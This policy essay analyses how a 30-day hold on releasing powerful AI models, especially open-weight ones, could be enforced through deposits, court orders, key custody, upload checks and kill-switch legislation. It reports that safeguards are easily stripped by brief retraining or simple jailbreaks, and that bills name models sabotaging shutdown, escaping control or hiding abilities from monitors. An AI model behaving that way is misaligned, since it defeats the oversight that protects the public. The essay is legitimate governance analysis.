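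Some people now collect open models to keep them from being removed. The website Pirate Face lists them as peer-to-peer downloads that it claims "can never be taken down". Such a file becomes unavailable once nobody shares it, but people would probably keep sharing a powerful model that a government had tried to suppress.

A model's size limits who can use the copies. Many of the altered models that 10a Labs counted are small enough to run on a laptop. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and needs at least 217 GB to run, which KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) calls a brutal hardware requirement. Few households have a machine that can run it, but the attackers a hold is mainly meant to stop can rent one.

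### Whether safeguards survive

The irreversibility of a release matters more because the safeguards inside today's models mostly don't stay in place. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific review, noted that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the techniques meant to make models resist misuse. Newer methods aim to make safeguards harder to remove, but the best of them withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

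AISI reported that safeguards had hardly impeded its evaluations of two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They published the study for Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but AISI has no such interest and had found much the same with GLM-5.2.

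*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that safeguards can be removed from closed models too. Researchers removed those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the service that lets customers train a hosted model further. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats closed models as safe, but a daily fine is still weaker against an open-weight release. A company that hosts a model can close the customer's account or end the training service, and a fine can push it to do so.

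Filtering dangerous material, such as detailed information on biological weapons, out of the training data works better than adding safeguards later, because a model can't easily recover knowledge it never had. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai helped to write, reports that models trained on filtered data resist hostile retraining far better than models given safeguards after training, without performing worse on unrelated tasks.

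Even a model trained on filtered data can use dangerous information that someone gives it, and researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities. Filtering probably helps less with hacking than with biology, because much of what a model needs to find software flaws is ordinary programming knowledge. It also can't protect the public from an ability that the developer meant to create. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

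### What comparable models already offer

Defenders of open weights reply that the damage from a release depends on what people could already get. They argue that if an equally capable model has been free to download for months, publishing a new one 20 days early changes little, and a $222 million fine would punish a minor breach. Tse and colleagues accept the principle and recommend the strictest review for open models that surpass the best closed ones and a much lighter review for models well behind them.

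Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones. CAISI and AISI ran their own tests, and the research group Epoch AI scored models on an index of cyber skill, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared scores on general benchmarks.

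| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Distance behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Average of several | General | About 4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |

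The gap on cyber skills seems to have narrowed since 2025, when AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for most of the year. Epoch's October 2026 figure for GLM-5.3 is no smaller than AISI's for GLM-5.2, but the two groups use different tests, so the figures don't show whether the gap has stopped shrinking.

These figures show that closed models reached the same skill months ago. That helps the defenders less than it may seem to, because the companies behind those models can monitor their users and cut off their access. The first open model at that level gives attackers a copy that nobody supervises. A regulator judging the added harm of an early release should therefore compare the model with the best one already open, not the best closed one.

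AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the strongest closed models to repair systems before attackers have similar ones. If an open model would normally arrive 93 days after its closed equivalent, publishing it 20 days early removes about a fifth of that time. If the gap is six and a half months, it removes about a tenth. The loss is real, but much smaller than "irreversible" suggests.

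A hold could use the same comparison to exempt open models that are no more capable than those already available. The exemption would need regular review. If each new model could pass by being only slightly more capable than the last, a series of releases that each looked harmless could add up to a large increase in danger.

### Developers abroad and anonymous uploaders

Many of the strongest open models come from companies from which the United States would struggle to collect a fine. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). Congress could write a hold that covered any developer offering a model to Americans, and a court might well rule against a Chinese company that ignored it. Collecting the money would be harder, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. The government would need to find money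 or property that the company keeps in the United States or in a country willing to help.

A foreign developer may still delay a release for its own reasons. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled settings. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy that works with Z.ai, said that to their knowledge this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

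So Z.ai, which is beyond the reach of any American fine, observed something close to a 14-day hold. The wait gave some defenders a head start, but judging by Anthropic's tests, it didn't produce lasting safeguards. Z.ai also chose the length of the delay and could have ended it at any time.

China could impose a hold on its own developers far more easily than the United States could. Shen (2026) reports in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that Beijing is weighing the security risks of open weights against their role in its technology strategy, and that analysts think tighter rules may be near. Without such rules, an American hold would delay American open-weight developers while their Chinese competitors published when they liked. A month's delay is a small disadvantage when competing models are several months apart, but it could decide which of two similar models becomes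 the standard choice.

Anonymous uploaders are harder still to fine, because the government has to know whom to sue. The person behind the altered GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed uses a pseudonym, and Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered other models without safeguards. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill might cover such a person in principle, since its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system. Someone who merely reposts an unaltered copy is probably not a developer under the bill. If either were fined $1 million a day, they would owe more within a week than most people earn in a lifetime, and the government would collect almost none of it.

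### Whether open weights need stricter rules

Because a fine can't end an open-weight breach, there is a case for treating open weights more strictly from the start, with a longer hold or a larger fine. GLM-5.3 strengthened that case. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the model within days by warning about open models with cyber skills near the best available, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so an open release could put those models at risk too.

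But open weights also do a great deal of good, some of it for safety. Hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending private data to another company, and researchers can examine how it works inside. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on phones with no signal. Stan reports that after AI agents built on American models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company used a Chinese open model to investigate. Open models can also cost less to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices help defenders on small budgets, but they also help attackers.

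An article in Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on securing computer systems. That may be right in the long run, but securing systems takes time, and a hold can provide some of that time.

Few people in the industry want a ban on open-weight models. In July 2026 Nvidia organized an open letter against limits on open weights, which OpenAI and Google signed a few days later. Anthropic didn't sign but also opposes a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Masnick (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. By September, in Mozilla's words, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

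A hold is much less restrictive than a ban. The Māori speech model would be just as useful a month later, and models like it would fall far below any sensible threshold. The stronger objection is that small developers with capable models may struggle to wait 30 days if they depend on each release to stay in business. A minimum fine of $1 million a day could also destroy such a company over an honest mistake about whether its model was covered.

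Spending is a poor guide to which developers a hold should exempt. Ball's draft statute requires a safety framework only from companies that have spent at least $1 billion on advanced AI research in three years, and it lists the burden on start-ups and open-source communities among its concerns. If a hold used a similar threshold, a company that trained a dangerous model cheaply, or altered someone else's, would be exempt, even though its weights would be just as impossible to recall as Google's. A threshold based on what the model can do would cover that company and still spare most small developers. The few it did catch could ask officials beforehand whether the hold applied.

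## Orders and safeguards that do not depend on a fine

A developer facing only a fine can still choose to release early and pay later. Other tools can make an early release harder, stop one in progress, or take away what the developer gained from it. Timing matters most for open weights, because a tool that works only after the upload can't bring the files back.

The table lists the main tools in the order they take effect. The speeds are rough estimates that assume the law gives officials clear powers.

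| Tool | What triggers it | Who acts | Speed | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Early release | Regulator | Days | Works | Works if large enough |
| Executive sign-off | Every planned release | Named executive | Before launch | Stops accidents | Stops accidents |
| Shared custody of weights | An attempt to unlock them | Developer and custodian | At once | Little use | Works unless the developer keeps another copy |
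| Agreement with hosting sites | Upload by a listed developer | Hosting site | Minutes | No use | Works on sites that agree |
| Whistleblower channel | An employee learns of a plan | Employee, then regulator | Hours to days | Works | Works before the upload |
| Court injunction | A planned or actual breach | Government lawyers and a judge | Hours to days | Works | Works before the upload |
| Suspension order | In current bills, danger or an incident | Regulator | Hours | Works | Works before the upload |
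| Takedown request | Files appear online | Regulator, then the site | Hours to days | No use | Slows copying |
| Disgorgement | Proof of profit | Court | Years | Works | Rarely works |
| Longer holds, lost contracts | A proven breach | Government agencies | Months | Works | Works on developers that need the government |
| Personal liability | A knowing breach | Prosecutors and a jury | Years | Works | Works on people within reach |

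### Before a release

The government collects a deposit up front and keeps it if the developer releases early. XCL and its partners paid years after their violation, but a developer that wanted a forfeited deposit back would have to wait for a court to rule. Similarly, under American customs law, an importer posts a bond before its goods leave the port and owes a set sum if it fails to return any that officers demand back. Tying up a deposit of $222 million, the fine in the earlier example, for 30 days would cost a developer that can earn 10% a year about $1.8 million.

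After *Jarkesy*, a developer might insist on a jury trial before the government could keep the deposit permanently. A deposit also can't deter a developer that never gives notice. For a company like Z.ai, with small sales and a huge market value, officials would have to base the deposit on market value and might have to accept shares instead of cash.

A law could also require a named executive to certify, before each release, that the hold has ended. Congress passed a similar requirement for company accounts after the Enron scandal. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a chief executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report faces up to 10 years in prison. Anthropic has proposed rules under which an AI company would name an officer responsible for its safety framework and confirm, before deploying a frontier model, that it had put the framework into practice. Certifying that a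 hold's end date has passed would be much simpler. Certification would probably have caught the mistake with WizardLM 2, whose developers skipped a required test, but it can't stop an executive who has decided to break the hold.

Shared custody makes the release depend on a second party. The developer encrypts the weights and splits the key so that neither it nor an outside custodian can open the file alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. In a simplified version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each party gets a different point on the line. Many lines pass through one point, so neither party can work out the key alone, but two points determine the line. On day 31, the custodian hands over its point.

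The weakness of custody is that the developer needs a working copy of the weights during the hold to test and repair the model, and it can publish that copy. Custody therefore protects better against one reckless employee than against a company decision to release the model.

Limits on outgoing traffic protect the working copy too. If the servers can send only 10 megabits a second, a 217 GB model takes about two days to transfer and a two-terabyte model takes more than 18 days. A cloud company could enforce the limit so that the developer couldn't lift it alone.

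Sites such as Hugging Face could agree in advance to check large uploads against a register of current holds and keep a listed model private until its hold ends. The check would take minutes and would not burden a developer whose hold had ended. A developer could avoid the check by using its own website, a foreign site or BitTorrent, but it would struggle to claim that such a release was an accident.

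All these measures work better if someone inside the company reports the problem. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, and protects them from retaliation. Under American securities law, an informant whose information leads to penalties of more than $1 million also receives 10% to 30% of the money collected, which would be $22 million to $67 million on a $222 million fine. But a tip that stops an upload on day 10 produces no fine to share, so a hold law would need a fixed reward for tips that prevent a breach.

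### Court orders

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the developer first. The order can last up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for up to another 14 if there is good cause. An order issued on day 11 of a hold could last until day 25, and an extension would cover the rest of the hold. A developer that ignored the order would be in contempt of court, and the judge could jail those responsible or impose fines that grow until the company obeys.

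The government normally has to show that it will probably win and that irreparable harm is likely without a court order. Irreparable harm could be hard to prove on day 11, when testers may have found nothing yet. The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives drops this requirement for the bill's own emergency orders. Once the government shows that someone has violated an emergency order or is about to, the court must issue an injunction. If a hold law used the same clause, the judge would only have to check whether the hold applied and whether it had ended.

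An injunction can keep the weights private if it is issued before they are uploaded. After an upload, it can require the developer to remove its own copy, but it generally doesn't bind strangers who copied the files independently.

### Orders from officials

The export controls of June 2026 show how quickly officials can take a hosted model offline. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) gives Anthropic's account. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month.

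European merger law has more formal powers, but they take longer to use. In October 2021, 72 days after Illumina closed its purchase of Grail, the European Commission imposed interim measures that required Illumina to keep Grail separate under independent management. The Commission ordered Illumina to undo the purchase in October 2023. A 30-day hold would have ended before even the interim measures took effect.

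The EU's AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine one that refuses. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. None of these measures would affect copies of published weights.

American bills would give officials stronger powers, but none would let officials use those powers solely because a model was released early. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a foreseeable and material risk of helping someone carry out a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days, longer than a 30-day hold. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding.

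The order would also cover altered versions of the model, including compressed ones, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, related companies, and people who knew of the order and acted with them. Someone who mirrored the weights independently could ignore it.

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 by Ted Lieu (a Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (a Republican), would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. No law currently guarantees that they can, according to Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Roll Call. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a "covered incident". These incidents include a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown, escaping control, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or causing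 at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended conduct. A model that obeyed every user, including criminals, could reach the public on day 11 without triggering this power.

The bill has other gaps as a way to enforce a hold. It covers models available through a hosted service or similar mechanism, and mentions the release of weights only as a factor for officials to consider when updating its definitions. An operator must also have earned $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, that would exclude any newly released model, though officials could change the definition. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

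The SAFE AI Act would also depend on a finding of danger. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. But officials impose a hold when they don't yet know how dangerous a model is. A hold law therefore needs its own suspension power, which should require only proof that the model has been released and the hold hasn't ended.

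Developers disagree about how much power officials should have. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a plan that OpenAI published in June. The plan, which is close to a hold, would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block the model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline. Khan points out that this would bind developers only as far as the evaluators had the staff and tools to finish in time. Anthropic proposed instead that the government be able to block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

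If weights get out, officials can still ask websites to remove them. The federal Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. A hold law could set a similar deadline, though the most determined users would have copies well before the deadline arrived.

### Taking away the gain

Disgorgement could supplement a fine after an early hosted release, as it did in the Flakeboard case. But a court that counted only sales made before day 31 would miss much of the gain, so the law should include later profits from contracts signed during the breach. It should also specify where the money goes. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court limited disgorgement under securities law to net profits and indicated that the money should generally go to victims. An early release has no obvious group of victims to repay,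 so Congress could direct the money to a fund for repairing software in hospitals and utilities.

Open-weight developers may have no sales revenue to surrender. They can instead gain a higher share price or a larger following, and a court would struggle to separate the effect of releasing 20 days early from everything else that moved the price.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes made companies delete their models. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo storage company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. Deletion makes sense when a company had no right to the data, but it would be excessive for a breach of a hold, which concerns only the timing of a release.

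A longer hold on the developer's next model may work better than either remedy. Suppose each day of delay costs a developer $10 million, and breaking one hold extends the next from 30 days to 60. The extra 30 days would cost $300 million, more than the $200 million gain in the earlier example, and the government wouldn't have to collect anything. The threat works only on a developer that plans to release another covered model and expects the government to stop it if it breaks the next hold too.

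Agencies could also refuse to buy from the developer. OpenAI's plan includes a "procurement gate", a condition for selling to the government, but Khan notes that it relies on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. A hold could use a simpler condition, that the developer has a record of waiting until the hold ended.

### Personal liability

Personal liability can deter the executives of a company that couldn't pay its fine. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone who willfully violates an emergency order, or willfully directs someone else to do so, could face up to 10 years in prison. Illumina's board doubled its liability insurance before it closed the Grail deal, but insurance can't protect executives from a prison sentence.

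Prosecutors would have to prove willfulness beyond a reasonable doubt, which would be difficult if the executive could plausibly claim that the model wasn't covered. American law sometimes allows a conviction without proof of willfulness. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem and hadn't. Prison would be much harder to justify without proof of willfulness, and the risk of it could deter careful people from taking jobs that involve signing releases.

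A fairer system would impose civil penalties on executives who carelessly allow an early release, such as a temporary ban on running an AI company. It would imprison only those who knowingly defy an order to stop. Neither penalty would affect an executive who stays abroad.

### Export controls and published weights

Export-control law already sets severe penalties for individuals. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum civil penalty is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and the government can also bar a company from exporting.

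These penalties are badly suited to open weights because most of the controls don't apply to published technology, meaning material that anyone can obtain without restriction. Companies also usually don't need permission to publish. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it also exempted published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

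A developer could need a license to send weights privately to one foreign customer but not to post them publicly. Congress could remove the exemption for published weights when a model is on hold, but it would then have to defend a direct ban on publication.

### The free-speech objection

American courts are more suspicious of an order not to publish, called a prior restraint, than of a penalty imposed afterwards. The order silences people before anyone has proved that their speech is unlawful, and courts can often punish them for disobeying it even if it turns out to be wrong. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Orders that block the release of open weights are therefore the hardest safeguards to defend in court, although they protect the public best. The hold itself could count as a prior restraint,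 because it temporarily bans publication.

The government's most useful precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had relied on public sources. The judge thought wrongly ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war. About six months later, a newspaper published a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on the order, so it is weak authority. The order also became ineffective once someone else published the information, and an order against one AI developer would fail in the same way if another released equally capable weights.

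Developers would rely on *Bernstein*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export license. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 that the export rules were an unlawful prior restraint on source code because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked adequate safeguards, such as prompt court review. The court later withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

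The panel stressed that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. It did not decide whether the same protection covered object code, the version that a computer runs and people can rarely read. Weights look more like object code, because nobody can find an argument by reading billions of numbers and most people download weights to run them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an injunction against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but held that the government could regulate what the program did.

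This reply has limits, because some researchers study weights to learn how models work, and publishing the weights lets others check scientific claims. But a hold delays that research by only 30 days.

Two rulings from 2025 help the government a little. In January the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American distribution. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech but applied a moderately strict test, because the law's main purpose was to stop a foreign adversary from collecting Americans' data. In May, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a Character.AI chatbot's output as speech. Neither case concerned model weights or an order not to publish.

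A short, fixed hold has a better chance of surviving a court challenge than an open-ended power to forbid publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required that any restraint before a court ruling be brief, that a court decide promptly, and that the censor carry the burden of proof. A hold that expires automatically meets the first condition. To meet the others, the government should have to go to court within a few days of ordering a developer not to publish, and prove that the hold applies.

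The objection is weaker for a hosted model, because the order suspends a service and the developer can still publish papers about the model. Users might argue that they have lost access to information, but they would get it back when the hold ended.

### Limits on officials

The same powers could let officials punish a company they dislike. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals don't make clear who would use the switches, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified.

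The events of June 2026 support these concerns. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, criticizes the controls on Fable 5 as improvised, lacking due process, and based on possibly questionable legal authority.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. If this clause had been in force in June, it might have blocked the export controls, depending on how the government justified them.

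But the bill would also delay court review. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Commerce Department would have to decide within another 30. No court could review a provisional order until there was a final one, except for a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A company could lose 45 days of sales before a judge considered whether the facts supported the order. The Lieu bill would let a company go to an appeals court sooner, but asking the department to reconsider wouldn't pause the shutdown.

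A suspension based on the date would leave officials less room for abuse than one based on danger, because anyone can check whether 30 days have passed. Officials could still abuse the decision about which models a hold covers, so a developer should be able to challenge that decision in court as soon as the hold begins. Officials should also have to publish each order and treat every developer that releases early the same way.

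### A scheme for a hosted model

The central tool for a hosted model would be a fast suspension order. For example, when the developer that gains $10 million a day from an early launch gives notice, an executive signs for the release date and the company pays a $25 million deposit. It launches on day 11. The regulator checks the register and orders the model offline that afternoon, and a judge reviews the order within three days while the model stays off.

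If the model is offline by the end of day 12, the developer has gained about $20 million instead of $200 million. A deposit of about $22 million, with a 90% chance of being lost, is then enough to deter early release, whereas deterring a $200 million gain would take a $222 million fine. The hold's clock stops while the model is available, so the developer can release it on day 33 at the earliest. Disgorgement recovers the profit from any customers who signed up during the two days and stayed.

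The regulator might not notice if a developer quietly gave a few large customers access, so rewards for employees who report it would matter more in those cases. A substantial fine would still be necessary for breaches that last for weeks. Criminal liability would apply only if an executive knowingly kept the model online after the order.

### A scheme for an open-weight model

For models with open weights, most enforcement has to happen before the upload. Limits on outgoing traffic and shared custody of the release copy would make it hard for one employee to publish the model. Hosting sites would check the register, which would catch most accidental releases. An employee who learned of a planned breach could earn a fixed reward for reporting it, and the government could then ask a judge for an order blocking the release while the files were still private.

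The deposit would have to cover the developer's entire expected gain, because no order could end the gain after two days. For a gain of $200 million and a 90% chance of forfeiture, the deposit would be about $222 million, roughly nine times the hosted developer's. A deposit that large would suit only the most dangerous models. For other covered models, the law would rely more on personal liability and a longer hold next time.

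If the weights got out anyway, the regulator would send takedown notices to slow their spread and give banks and utilities immediate access so they could start repairs. A foreign developer with no deposit, staff or property in the United States would escape nearly all of this. Officials could then rely only on hosting sites that had agreed to check the register or had to obey a takedown notice.
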